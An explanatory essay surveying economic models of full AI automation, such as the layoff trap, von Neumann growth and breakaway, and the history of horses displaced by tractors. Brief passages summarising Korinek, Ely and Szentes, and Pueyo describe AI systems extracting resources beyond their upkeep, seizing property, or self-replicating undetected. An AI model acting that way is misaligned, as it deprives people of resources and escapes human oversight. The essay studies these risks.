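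Imas thinks negative growth is unlikely. People would probably keep some of their work, so the labor share would fall less. They would also think of new things to want, as earlier generations did with air conditioning and foreign travel, and investors would back the firms that supplied them. Governments would respond with social insurance, shorter working weeks or a public investment fund before output fell that far. Full automation rules out the first reason by assumption. New wants and new investment could still rescue output, but if the new wants belong to owners, workers would still earn nothing. Only the government's response would give workers an income, and Imas expects political pressure to bring it about.

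### What a central bank can do

Whether an economy reaches the interest-rate floor depends largely on the central bank. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, a Pompeu Fabra University working paper, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model an economy in which workers spend all their wages and capitalists, the richest tenth, like holding wealth for its own sake. AI raises the share of tasks that machines do from 40 to 43 percent. With everyone employed, this would eventually raise output by 10 percent.

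If the central bank instead holds the real interest rate where it was, output falls by 7 percent. Capitalists receive 43 percent of the smaller output, the same amount as 40 percent of the old one, so as a group they earn what they did before. Workers bear the whole loss, which is about 12 percent of their income. Fornaro and Wolf call this a "paradox of productivity." Each firm automates to cut costs and sell more, but together the firms reduce demand so much that sales can fall even for those that automated.

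If a central bank keeps everyone employed, the slump becomes a boom in which capitalists' income rises by about 18 percent and workers' by about 4 or 5 percent. Owners therefore have a strong interest in avoiding the slump, and they can do so by supporting lower interest rates, without giving anything to consumers.

Fornaro and Wolf see two difficulties with this. Automation reduces firms' need for labor, so real wages have to fall at first if everyone is to stay employed. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so prices have to rise instead, and the central bank must tolerate some inflation. Later, once the investment boom is over, weak spending by workers pulls interest rates down, possibly to zero, where the central bank can do no more. If that happens, they recommend an employment subsidy funded by a tax on capitalists, which lowers firms' costs and gives money to people who will spend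 it. They stress that they are not predicting a slump.

The paper's example is far from full automation, because people still do 57 percent of the tasks. Under full automation, an employment subsidy would not help people, because nobody would employ them. The return on machines would also be higher. In the example, a machine makes goods worth 24 percent of its own cost each year and loses 15 percent to wear. If it needed no human help, its owner would earn about 9 percent a year, well above the initial 5.5 percent return on capital. The goods can be used as machines, so owners would want to build more machines even if consumers bought nothing extra. The slump in this model depends on firms needing customers before investment is profitable, and complete automation might remove that condition.

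### Too little saving instead of too much

Benzell and colleagues also model an economy that shrinks as its technology improves, but for the opposite reason. People live for two periods, working and saving when young and spending everything they have when old. Some workers write software, which the paper calls code, and the rest provide services such as counseling. Code and machines together make all the goods.

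Then code becomes more durable, so that 70 percent of it survives into the next generation instead of none. Demand for programmers rises at first because their work now lasts, and wages rise by 11 percent. But as old code piles up, firms need fewer people to write new code. Programmers move into services, and in the long run everyone's wage falls to 32 percent below its starting level. Young people on low wages save little and put part of their savings into the rights to old code, so the stock of machines shrinks by 65 percent. National income first rises by 16 percent but ends up 13 percent below its starting level, while the labor share drops from 76 to 58 percent. People who were young when the technology arrived are better off over their lifetimes, but their descendants are worse off.

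With a much stronger preference for saving, the same invention leaves national income 18 percent higher in the long run and wages almost unchanged.

Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, presents this as an answer to what happens when no one can afford what robots produce. That is accurate in the unusual sense that the young can't afford enough new machines to replace the old ones. Everyone still has a job, and shops are not full of unsold goods. In Imas's model, owners save more than firms want to invest, whereas in *Robots Are Us* nobody saves enough to maintain the capital stock. Giving people money to spend at once would therefore help in Imas's model but could make things worse in *Robots Are Us*.

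Much therefore depends on what owners do with their wealth. Kotlikoff defends the assumption that each generation spends all it has by arguing that there is hardly any evidence that people widely care about the next one. Fornaro and Wolf rely on research finding that the richest Americans save a growing share of their income as they get richer. If a small group of very wealthy people owned most of the machines, they would seem more likely to save in this way than to spend everything, and the capital stock would not depend on workers' savings. Kotlikoff reports that one journal after another has rejected the paper as too conjectural. The mechanism is sound, but it applies best to an economy where ordinary workers' savings pay for the machines.

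Benzell and colleagues propose taxing the workers who gain from the early boom and saving the proceeds. The savings would maintain the capital stock and pay for a basic stipend as wages decline. The beneficiaries are mostly people not yet born, who can't buy anything from today's firms in return.

Automation can also reduce consumption even without a slump or a shortage of jobs. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, Bayraktar (2026) uses a model in which prices adjust until firms sell everything they make. Consumption and capital still fall if automation hits low-skilled workers hard, much existing equipment becomes obsolete and the profits go to few households. Both rise with larger productivity gains, less obsolescence and broader ownership. Bayraktar calls the case in which they fall a stress test, and a rough comparison with US data puts the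 current economy near the boundary between the two cases.

### The layoff trap

None of these models includes an individual firm deciding whether to replace its staff while knowing that its staff are somebody's customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, put that decision at the center. In their model, N identical firms share a market equally. Replacing a worker with AI saves a firm s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. The worker then spends less, which lowers the whole sector's sales by ℓ:

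ℓ = share of income spent in the sector × share of lost income not replaced × wage

The firm that replaces the worker keeps the whole saving s but loses only ℓ/N in sales, because the rest of the lost sales would have gone to its rivals.

In the paper's example, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and new jobs or benefits replace 30 percent of lost pay. At a wage of $100, replacing one worker saves the firm $70. The worker's income falls by $70 and the sector's sales fall by $35. If ten firms share those sales equally, the firm that replaced the worker loses $3.50 and its rivals together lose $31.50.

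Automating also gets harder with each job, since a firm starts with the easiest ones. Suppose the cost of fitting AI into a job rises steadily from nothing for the first job to $100 for the last. If the firms could act together, they would automate 35 percent of jobs and stop when this cost reached $35, because beyond that point the $70 saving would no longer cover both the fitting and the lost sales. With very many firms, each one ignores its tiny share of the lost sales and continues until the cost reaches $70.

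| | No automation | Best for firms jointly | Many competing firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs automated | 0% | 35% | 70% |
| Change in profit per original job | $0 | +$6.13 | $0 |
| Workers' income per original job | $100 | $75.50 | $51 |

The firms automate twice as much as would be best for them collectively. With these numbers, they replace 70 percent of their workers but earn exactly what they would have earned if none of them had automated, because competition eliminates the gain. Each firm can foresee this, but its most profitable choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do, so it still does best by automating. An agreement to hold back would fail for the same reason, unless someone could enforce it.

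Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine the usual remedies. A basic income raises sales and living standards, but a firm's customers receive it however many workers the firm replaces, so the firm automates just as much. The higher profits may also attract new firms, and each firm then bears a smaller part of the damage it causes. A tax on profits doesn't change how much automation is most profitable. Giving workers shares in their firms helps somewhat, because part of the profit returns to people who spend it in the sector.

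The policy that works in the model is a tax on each automated job equal to the sales that rivals lose. In the example, the tax is $31.50 with ten firms and close to $35 with a very large number. It brings automation down to 35 percent. If the government returns the revenue to the firms, they earn as much as they would by cooperating. The government could also spend the revenue on retraining, which would replace more of the lost income and let the tax fall over time.

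No firm will voluntarily share its profits to support demand. If one of the ten firms gives its workers a dollar, they spend 50 cents in the sector, and only five cents of that returns to the firm. Ford would have had the same problem raising wages to sell cars, and more competition makes it worse.

### If owners spend as well

The trap depends heavily on the basic model's assumption that owners spend nothing in the sector. In the example, each layoff takes $70 from a worker and gives it to an owner, leaving aside the cost of integrating the AI. If owners, like workers, spent half their income in the sector, sales would not change and there would be no trap. If they spent a fifth of their income there, the sector would still lose about $26 in sales for each automated job, compared with $35 when they spend nothing.

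Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine this case and conclude that owners are unlikely to spend enough to close the gap. That is plausible for a single sector, since rich people don't eat at fast-food restaurants twice as often when their dividends double, but it is much less clear for a whole economy. Owners can buy other things or invest, and so can the AI suppliers who receive the remaining $30. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the choice of a single sector conservative, because layoffs in one sector also reduce sales in others. But owners' spending in those other sectors would offset some of that loss. Unless the owners' savings lie idle, as they do at Imas's interest-rate floor, the trap may mostly move sales from firms that serve workers to firms that serve owners and investors.

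The model also measures sales in dollars. More productive AI makes the trap worse, because each firm produces more to take customers from the others, and none succeeds. But prices fall as well, so the dollar measure understates what people can buy, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge. They present the trap as a vulnerability and don't claim that it is happening now. If it were happening on a large scale, profits would be shrinking during mass layoffs, a combination that is hard to explain in other ways.

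### When firms would keep their workers

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) describes a better reason for firms to hold back. Its model is set in a region of law offices, design studios and similar businesses, all of which already use AI. A firm can keep a full team of specialists, whose salaries it has to pay even when business is slow, or replace much of the team with AI that it pays for by the job. The full team provides a better service, so the firm earns a wider margin on each dollar of sales. That extra margin more than covers the salaries only when the market is busy.

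Two outcomes can then sustain themselves. If all the firms keep their teams, the salaries support enough local spending to make the teams worthwhile. If all the firms automate, the market shrinks and none can afford to rebuild its team alone, even though all would earn more if they all rebuilt. The problem remains even if the firms are locally owned, because the fees for AI still leave the region. Banerjee and Wang propose that automated firms pay those that keep their teams, much as carmakers in California that sell too few electric vehicles buy credits from those that sell more. The payments stop once the teams are back, because keeping them is then profitable.

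This is the most favorable result for the consumer claim in any of these models, because firms choose to keep paying people and earn more by doing so. However, it depends on people making the service better. If AI alone can match the team, as it can under full automation, the wider margin disappears and firms have no reason to pay the salaries, even in a busy market. The region is also a special case because money can leave it, whereas for the world as a whole, the AI supplier's income is part of demand.

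A fall in demand can thus hurt every firm in a market without giving any one of them a reason to support its customers. Competition only partly explains this. Suppose one person owned all ten firms in the layoff example and fitting AI into a job cost nothing, which might be nearly true once machines can install other machines. The owner would bear all of the lost sales, but replacing a worker would still save $70 and cost $35, so the owner would replace them all. Keeping workers employed so that they keep buying would be profitable only if AI cost more than $65 for each $100 of wages, and this reason to keep them weakens as the machines get cheaper.

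## Models of an economy without human consumers

In the demand models, firms cut production when households buy less, because households are the final customers. In a hypothetical machine-only economy, machines and the firms that run them would make and use all the output, and no person would consume anything. If production could continue and grow under those conditions, an economy would not need human buyers.

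Some academic economists share the popular view that an economy could not function without human consumers. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, expects collapsing wages to leave firms short of customers. That is a real danger for a bakery, but a less obvious one for a power company that sells electricity to a robot factory and buys the factory's robots.

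### Goods made from other goods

In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945, first presented in 1932), the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy can grow if it makes its goods mainly from one another. In his model, each production process uses up some goods and produces others one period later, in fixed proportions, and doubling the inputs doubles the output. He assumed that natural resources and labor are unlimited.

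Suppose there are only two goods, energy and machines. Making one unit of energy uses up 0.2 units of energy and 0.3 machines. Making one machine uses up 0.4 units of energy and 0.1 machines. A stock of 2 units of energy and 1.5 machines is then exactly enough to make 4 units of energy and 3 machines:

energy used = 4 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.4 = 2

machines used = 4 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.5

Both stocks have doubled, and they can double again in the next period. If energy and machines each cost $1 a unit, the firms now have $7 worth of goods to sell. They sell to one another, since each firm needs inputs for the next period.

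| Buyer | Energy bought | Machines bought | Spending | Income from sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy firms | 1.6 | 2.4 | $4 | $4 |
| Machine firms | 2.4 | 0.6 | $3 | $3 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | $7 | $7 |

The firms sell everything they make, and the proceeds pay for everything they buy. Consumption, government spending and net exports are all zero, so investment demand accounts for all output. Each unit costs 50 cents to make and sells for $1, so money invested in this economy doubles every period, as the goods do. Von Neumann proved that, in general, the interest factor equals the growth factor, and both equal the fastest expansion that the available technology allows.

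His rules also imply that, without human consumers, firms would stop making goods that only people want. If firms produce more of a good than anyone uses, its price is zero, and firms don't run processes that lose money. A toaster factory in the two-good economy would have no customers and would close. Losing human buyers would ruin firms that serve people, and probably many of their suppliers, but power plants and robot factories would still have a market.

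Such an economy may not grow. Von Neumann noted that the growth factor can be below 1, because the processes "may really be unproductive". If each process in the example used up two and a half times as much input, the stocks would shrink by a fifth every period. Whether real machines could sustain themselves therefore depends largely on engineering. In a lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Anton Korinek suggests estimating future growth from the time robots and server farms would together take to double themselves. The assumption of unlimited resources is a more serious weakness, since an economy that keeps doubling will eventually run short of land, energy or minerals.

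### Consumption as a subtraction

If people consume a quarter of the output, they take 1 of the 4 units of energy and 0.75 of the 3 machines, perhaps to heat their homes and drive around. The remaining 3 units of energy and 2.25 machines become 6 and 4.5 in the next period, so growth falls from 100 percent to 50 percent. If people consumed half, the economy would not grow. After ten periods, the economy would be 1,024 times its original size without consumers and 58 times if people consumed a quarter of the output.

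Von Neumann's own model included workers, but he counted their food as an input to production, like fuel, and assumed that all income beyond the necessities of life was reinvested. Suppose that producing each unit of energy and each machine also requires some labor, and that feeding the workers takes another 0.1 units of energy. The maximum growth rate then drops from 100 to 67 percent. Replacing the workers with machines that needed no extra inputs would raise it back to 100 percent. People are in this economy because they are useful as workers, and their purchases never help it grow.

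Growing as fast as possible is an odd goal. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* contrasts it with modern growth theory, which values consumption and looks for the best path over time. But the two approaches can give similar results for long periods. According to the turnpike theorems, the best path largely overlaps with the path of fastest expansion, much as a driver on a long trip spends most of it on the highway. If people in the two-good economy cared only about having a feast in period ten, they would consume nothing until then. An economy with hardly any consumption could therefore still serve human purposes, provided that people own it and eventually consume what it produces.

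National statistics might not show which kind of economy people were living in. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, use resources that could otherwise go to human consumption or reinvestment. If output rose from 100 to 300 while the agents' own use rose from 20 to 260, measured output would triple, but the amount left for people and new investment would fall from 80 to 40. The paper predicts that such a boom would end in a crash, because unchecked agents take shortcuts and then fail together. In its more hopeful case, the agents produce enough to cover their own resource use and a large increase in human consumption.

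### Machines as customers

Economists normally treat people as agents, who consume and supply labor, and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, describes both as entities that absorb resources to maintain themselves, improve or multiply, and that supply work. An accountant would call what people absorb consumption and what machines absorb an operating cost or an investment, but the seller gets paid in both cases. The machines don't have to want anything, since a thing can absorb resources without being conscious (Korinek 2018, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*).

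For all markets to clear, what people absorb plus what machines absorb must equal output:

X_h + X_m = Y

This can hold when X_h, the human part, is zero. Unlike von Neumann, Korinek includes a fixed input such as land, T, as in the earlier example of falling wages. In the simplest version of the model,

Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

where L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, A_h and A_m are their productivities, and α is the share of output that goes to landowners. Either population grows if it gets more than its upkeep and shrinks if it gets less.

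Suppose that a person and a machine are equally productive, that a machine needs a quarter of a person's upkeep, and that α is 0.5. Output is then the square root of the product of land and the total number of people and machines. Each column below shows an economy with 3 million units of land that can sustain itself indefinitely. Output is measured in units of one person's upkeep, and all figures are in millions.

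| | People only | As many people as possible | As many machines as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Machines | 0 | 8 | 48 |
| Output | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Absorbed by people | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Absorbed by machines | 0 | 2 | 12 |

In Korinek's model, an economy without people produces the most, and machines use all of its output. Korinek therefore rejects as a "fallacy" the idea that humans are needed to provide demand.

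Technology is the same in all three columns. The second and third differ in who gets the income from land. In the second, each machine earns 0.25, which just covers its upkeep, so the number of machines stops growing at 8 million. People also earn 0.25 each from work, a quarter of what they need to live, and survive because they own the land and collect 3 million in rent. In the third column, a machine's work earns only half of its upkeep, so the number of machines can hold steady only if they, or the firms that run them, also receive the land rent.

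So the fact that humans are not needed as buyers doesn't mean that humans will not be buyers. In the second column, they buy two-thirds of all output, although the economy could run without them. (The 4 million people live at subsistence only because the model lets the population grow until they do. If it stayed at 3 million, each person would have a quarter more than they needed.)

Korinek also considers what happens if machines keep getting more productive. The human population and the value of human labor then fall to zero unless one of three conditions holds:

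- Machines have no property rights, so people keep everything beyond the machines' upkeep.
- Machines have no use for any of the scarce inputs that people's goods require.
- Machines need something that only human labor can help produce.

Full automation rules out the last condition. The second seems unlikely, since growing food takes land and energy that data centers also need. Human survival in this model therefore depends mostly on owning property. People could lose that property gradually to machines that save more patiently, to machines clever enough to extract more than their upkeep, or by force. The law may never let an AI own property, but Korinek sees large technology corporations as possible forerunners of AI owners, because they accumulate wealth while their shareholders have little control over it.

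Korinek's suggested remedies include a regular subsistence income and property rights reserved for humans. He says in his lecture that he is describing a possibility, and that he doesn't think people want an economy "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines".

### When automation no longer needs workers' savings

An economy that machines could eventually keep going might still need people to build it. In *Robots Are Us*, workers' savings pay for the machines, so falling wages eventually shrink the capital stock. Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when that dependence ends in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*.

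Their model, from October, has capital, human labor and artificial labor as inputs. Artificial labor is AI that does a worker's tasks but that people can own and accumulate as they do machines. Continuing to automate is expensive because someone has to replace worn-out equipment, keep the AI up to date and extend it to new tasks. "Breakaway" happens when savings from capital and artificial-labor income cover this whole cost, so automation can continue without workers' savings.

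Suppose, for illustration, that the owners of capital and artificial labor save 40 percent of their income and workers save 10 percent.

| | Before breakaway | After breakaway |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 98 |
| Income from capital and artificial labor | 50 | 70 |
| Income from human labor | 50 | 28 |
| Owners' saving | 20 | 28 |
| Workers' saving | 5 | 2.8 |
| Cost of continuing to automate | 24 | 26 |
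| Owners' saving minus the cost | −4 | +2 |

Before breakaway, owners' saving falls short by 4, and workers' saving makes up the difference. Afterward, the owners can pay for everything themselves. Output falls slightly in the example, and Edhan and Hellman show that this is possible. Automating a task too early can lower output and still bring breakaway closer, because it moves income from workers to owners.

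Breakaway differs from full automation. Owners may be able to finance further automation while people still do many of the tasks, and an almost fully automated economy may still need workers' savings. Breakaway also doesn't determine what people earn. More artificial labor always increases owners' saving, but it lowers total labor income only if the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labor is above 1 divided by capital's share of output. With a capital share of 0.3, the threshold is about 3.3, the same as in the earlier example with land.

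Some jobs can survive for a long time because most jobs combine several tasks. If every job has five essential tasks and machines can do 90 percent of all tasks, about 41 percent of jobs still need a person for at least one task. If machines can do 99 percent of tasks, that share falls to about 5 percent. Total labor income can then shrink toward zero while the remaining jobs pay as well as before, or better.

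The consumer argument overlooks workers' importance as savers. In the model, owners who need workers' savings have some reason to care about wages, but this reason is temporary. Edhan and Hellman show that investors who expect wages to fall may start relying less on workers' savings while those savings are still valuable.

The model cannot show whether a shortage of buyers would stop automation, because its firms sell everything they make. In the right-hand column, owners consume 42 and workers about 25, so people still buy around two-thirds of the output and the model doesn't describe a machine-only economy. Edhan and Hellman do not specify who owns the capital and the artificial labor. If the former workers owned these assets, they could keep consuming after their wages were gone.

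### Owners who want something for their money

People own today's firms, directly or through pension funds, governments and charities, and most of them invest to have more to spend later. An owner who reinvested everything forever would never get to spend any of it. Some human consumption will therefore almost certainly continue as long as people own the machines, which is a strong objection to treating von Neumann's economy as a forecast.

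The consumers may be very few, though. If a handful of owners in the two-good economy consume a tenth of the output, the economy grows by 80 percent a period, and everyone else has nothing to spend. The owners may see their own consumption as the reason the economy exists, but the economy doesn't need it to keep running. It would grow faster if they reinvested that tenth instead.

Purchases influence what an automated economy makes. In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026), McAllester considers an economy in which people take no part in production or management, and treats each purchase as a vote on what to produce. The paper uses a theorem by the economist Leonid Kantorovich to explain how these votes also affect the production of goods that no consumer buys.

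Suppose a car sells for $20,000, and everything that goes into it except the engine costs $15,000. Consumers don't buy engines separately, but a planner who wants to give consumers as much as possible, valued at market prices, should value an engine at $5,000, its shadow price. Kantorovich showed that under the best plan, every process in use breaks even at such prices, and no unused process would make a profit. Competing firms, each pursuing only its own profit, can therefore arrive at the same plan. If people lose interest in cars and nothing else needs the engines, their shadow price falls to zero and firms stop making engines.

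In McAllester's economy, all value comes from what people buy, while in von Neumann's, energy and machines have prices although nobody consumes them. Both economies consist of similar lists of processes, but McAllester makes human consumption the goal from the start, on the grounds that an automated economy should serve humanity. The theorem shows how to pursue that goal, but it gives the owners of the machines no reason to adopt it. McAllester also acknowledges that rich people's purchases carry more weight than poor people's, and suggests that purchases would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income.

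People could also lose some of this influence by leaving their shopping to AI. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that an AI that buys things for someone may misjudge what they want. If these mistakes are independent and average out, prices in a large market will still reflect people's wants. But if many AI shoppers share a bias, for instance toward a particular marketplace, prices will be wrong, and firms will produce too much of some things and too little of others.

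### How people could stop being buyers

Even if nobody has a reason to build an economy in which machines buy everything, one might still arise, for example through competition between firms. Pueyo (2018) argues in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that firms grow mainly out of the earnings they keep, so those that pay less to households grow faster. Suppose that half the firms in the two-good economy pay a quarter of their output to human owners, and the other half pay nothing because they have no effective owners or belong to one another. After ten periods, the second group holds about 95 percent of all assets. Pueyo concludes that income from profits would be unstable, and that demand would shrink to firms' investment demand, even though this "would serve no purpose". Wealthy people would be no safer than anyone else, since automated trading could replace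 them in deciding where money goes.

However, people's income can still grow while their share shrinks. The firms with human owners have also grown 58-fold, and so have the payments to those owners. People become poorer only if the other firms outbid them for something scarce. Pueyo expects this to happen with food and other essentials, and compares it to the role of biofuels in recent famines.

Pueyo's thought experiment also assumes that governments barely interfere. If a government took a quarter of every firm's output in tax and gave it to households, all firms would grow more slowly, but none would gain an advantage from having no human owners. Firms might avoid the tax by moving abroad, and Pueyo thinks global competition already makes such policies difficult. The argument also assumes that ownerless firms exist, which would require some people to give up or lose their claims.

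People could own everything and still end up with nothing to buy. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which people own all the firms and all the electricity, and want only consumer goods. The software in each machine determines how much of its output consists of copies of itself. An efficient machine makes one copy, to replace itself, and then makes consumer goods. Suppose a copying error creates a few machines that make 1.1 copies each. If nobody can tell the difference, firms give these machines as much electricity as the others. Their number grows by 10 percent per generation while the number of efficient machines stays the same. If they start out as one machine in a million, they match the efficient machines in number after roughly 145 generations, assuming nothing else changes.

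With perfect information, the market can prevent this. Buyers pay less for the faulty machines, so it becomes unprofitable to give them much electricity, and they stop spreading. But any imperfection in the information undoes this protection. Smaller faults are harder to detect, and Ely and Szentes prove that for small enough faults, the price penalty shrinks much faster than the advantage in copying. Slightly faulty machines can therefore always invade an efficient economy. In the only stable outcome, machines make nothing but machines and humans consume nothing. In the version where buyers cannot distinguish between machines at all, machines and electricity both end up with a price of zero, so people have no income from the productive assets, even though they own all of them.

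The result is surprising because no machine owns anything and every owner wants to consume. It assumes that people cannot rewrite the software, or scrap the machines and start again from one they have checked. It also describes only where the process ends, not how long it takes. Over 145 generations, people would have time to notice the shops emptying. They could then ban or replace the machines, but offering more money for the remaining goods would not help firms identify which machines to unplug.

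## The historical record: what happened to working horses

A machine-only economy is hypothetical, but machines have already replaced one large labor force almost completely. In the early twentieth century, horses and mules pulled most of the plows in the United States and ate the crops from about a quarter of its harvested cropland. By 1960 few of them still worked, so consuming on that scale had not stopped machines from replacing them.

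The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in 1966, when the decline of working horses was recent, and again in 1983, in the version people now quote. He expected the role of humans "as the most important factor of production" to diminish, as the role of horses in farming had diminished when tractors arrived. Edwards explains that the catchier wording in the title of *'Humans could go the way of horses'* (2026) is a later abridgment. Leontief's warning was about work, and applying the comparison to consumption requires considering that the horses' owners paid for their oats.

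### Growth until the 1910s, then collapse

Published horse counts differ widely because some cover only farms and some leave out mules. The longest consistent series comes from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), whose *Livestock and Livestock Products* tables cover horses, mules and donkeys on farms in the 48 contiguous states. The last column below shows tractors' share of farm pulling power, from Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001).

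| Year | Farm horses, mules and donkeys (millions) | Tractors' share of pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 | – |
| 1870 | 8.3 | – |
| 1900 | 21.5 | – |
| 1920 | 25.2 | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 1959 | 2.9 | 97% (1960) |

The number of animals grew fivefold between 1840 and 1900, slightly faster than the human population. (Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* gives a sixfold increase, which is too high for this series.) Annual estimates put the peak at 26.7 million in 1918. By 1959 the number was 88 percent lower than in 1920.

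Cities gave up their horses first. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates that the number of horses off farms fell 89 percent, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. The number on farms fell only 8 percent over the same 15 years.

Railways had not started this decline, though they quickly ended long-distance coaching. Between Liverpool and Manchester, 29 coaches ran each day in early 1830 and only one in 1833. But trains carry goods only from station to station, so every new line created work for horses at both ends. The number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Canals had also made horses more productive without making them redundant. A horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, and people responded to the lower cost by shipping far more.

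Steam power did badly on farms. *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* describes steam engines that weighed more than 30,000 pounds, sank into wet soil and could explode. In the late nineteenth century, farmers added far more horsepower by buying horses than by buying steam engines.

An observer in 1900 could have pointed to a century of new machines and growing demand for horses. Each machine had taken over some tasks and left others, which often became more valuable. The internal combustion engine differed because engineers kept extending it to the remaining tasks. Early gasoline tractors could plow but could not cultivate growing crops. The Farmall, which went on sale in 1924, could do both. Rubber tires, which one manufacturer introduced in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling too. In 1940, 53 percent of farms had horses or mules and no tractor, and another 19 percent had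 both. Within a few years, most farms no longer needed a horse for any job.

### How a horse stopped being worth its feed

People who compared costs at the time often found that horses were still cheaper. In December 1926, the Wairarapa Daily Times' *Power on the Farm* reported a University of Illinois expert's view that practically all cost studies so far favored the horse. Olmstead and Rhode explain that such results were misleading because tractors lowered the price of horses by competing with them and the price of feed by helping farmers grow more. Adjusted for inflation, a mature horse in 1925 cost less than half what it had in 1915, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. These lower prices kept horses competitive for a while but also made it unprofitable to raise new ones.

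The invented figures below show how this works. They assume that a horse works for ten years, and they ignore interest.

| | Before tractors | Early tractors | Better tractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a year's work | $100 | $90 | $70 |
| A year's upkeep | $80 | $78 | $74 |
| Ten years' work minus upkeep | $200 | $120 | −$40 |
| Cost of raising a colt | $150 | $140 | $130 |

Before tractors, a farmer will pay up to $200 for a grown horse that costs $150 to raise, so breeders make money. With early tractors, the horse is still worth feeding, but nobody will pay enough to cover the cost of raising another. With better tractors, even the existing horse costs more to keep than its work is worth, because the value of its work has fallen further than the cost of its upkeep.

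Olmstead and Rhode call the ratio of a horse's price to the cost of raising one "Dobbin's q", after a similar ratio that economists use for machines and buildings. They estimate that a lasting 10 percent fall in this ratio reduced the number of colts per horse by about 7 to 9 percent. By around 1930, breeders were producing half of the 1.3 million colts needed each year to maintain the population. By the mid-1920s, horses and mules made up 15 to 30 percent of new pulling power, although they still provided most of the power in use.

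Falling feed prices didn't save horses, partly because horses also needed shelter, veterinary care and attention. Farmers spent about 792 million hours caring for horses and mules in 1944, or more than 60 hours per animal. A horse also ate on days it didn't work, while an idle tractor used no fuel.

Economists often say that new technology lowers prices, which leaves people with more money to spend on other things and so creates new work for anyone it displaces. In *What would "peak human" look like?*, DeLong replies that by the same reasoning, horses should have had enough useful work to pay for their oats and grooming. People could have one advantage over horses. Tractors did little to reduce the cost of looking after a horse, whereas full automation could make nearly everything a person needs cheaper, including care. Wages could then fall further and still cover the cost of living, unless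 land or energy became expensive.

### The crops that horses ate

Each year, a working horse ate about 70 bushels of oats, 15 to 20 bushels of corn and at least a ton of hay, and grazed an acre of pasture, according to USDA estimates in the newspaper article *Horse Holding Its Own Despite Machine Age*. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that each mature farm horse needed about three acres of cropland. Between 1880 and 1920, farm horses and mules consumed the output of roughly 22 percent of harvested cropland, and animals in cities and mines consumed another 5 percent.

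Cropland used to feed horses and mules peaked at 93 million acres in 1915, then fell to 65 million by 1930 and 5 million by 1960. Around 1910, farm horses and mules had also fed on another 80 million acres of pasture, and most of that also became available for other uses.

Draft animals accounted for much of the demand for some crops. A chapter by the historian George Ellenberg, reprinted by Miller in *Book Review*, gives one estimate that they normally ate 68 percent of the nation's oats, 45 percent of its hay, 25 percent of its rye and 24 percent of its corn.

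Farmers did suffer from the loss. As they got rid of horses, they used the land that had grown feed for food and fiber crops, and put dairy cows and beef cattle on the pasture. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that this additional land almost surely depressed crop and livestock prices, contributed to the upheavals in farming between the world wars and increased pressure for government help. They don't estimate how much of the fall in prices it explains, and prices also fell for other reasons, including growing competition from farmers abroad.

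In this respect the case resembles the demand models, but the land stayed in use once there were fewer horses to feed. Farmers harvested about as many acres in 1960 as in 1910 and produced much more for human use. The change hurt many feed growers but, in the long run, helped people who bought food. The case shows that an economy can lose a very large group of consumers and grow richer, but it can't show that an economy could manage without human buyers, since people bought the additional food.

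### The campaign to keep horses as customers

Some people defended horses by arguing, in effect, that farmers needed the demand horses created. Horse breeders and related businesses formed the Horse Association of America in late 1919, and it raised more than $70,000 in its first eight months. Miller's reprint lists grain marketers, veterinarians and farriers among the association's supporters. Its secretary, Wayne Dinsmore, had previously worked for breeders of Percherons, a type of draft horse.

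In *Motor Age Cause of Farmers Loss*, a newspaper report, Dinsmore blamed cars, trucks and tractors for farmers' losses in three markets. Farmers could no longer sell as many horses and mules, or as much hay and grain to feed them. They also received less for everything else, because land that had fed horses now produced food for people. Howard, the president of the American Farm Bureau Federation, advised farmers to use more horses and fewer tractors, since feeding grain at home would "make a better market" for the surplus. An editorial, *Farmers Would Make a Mistake*, called this a harmful retreat from the age of machinery.

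Dinsmore was right that fewer horses meant lower demand for oats. But 5.4 million American farms had horses or mules in 1925, and one farmer's team did not noticeably affect the price of oats. A farmer who kept a team to support oat prices would have paid the whole cost of keeping it, while oat growers across the country shared the benefit. As in the layoff trap, each farmer could see that the switch to tractors was lowering prices and still do better by buying one.

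The association seems to have understood this, because it spent much of its effort arguing about costs. In one leaflet, it called the mule "the only fool proof tractor ever built" and described an Oklahoma ranch where tractors had cost three times as much as mules. Even Dinsmore recommended horses only where they could do the work as cheaply and efficiently as other forms of power.

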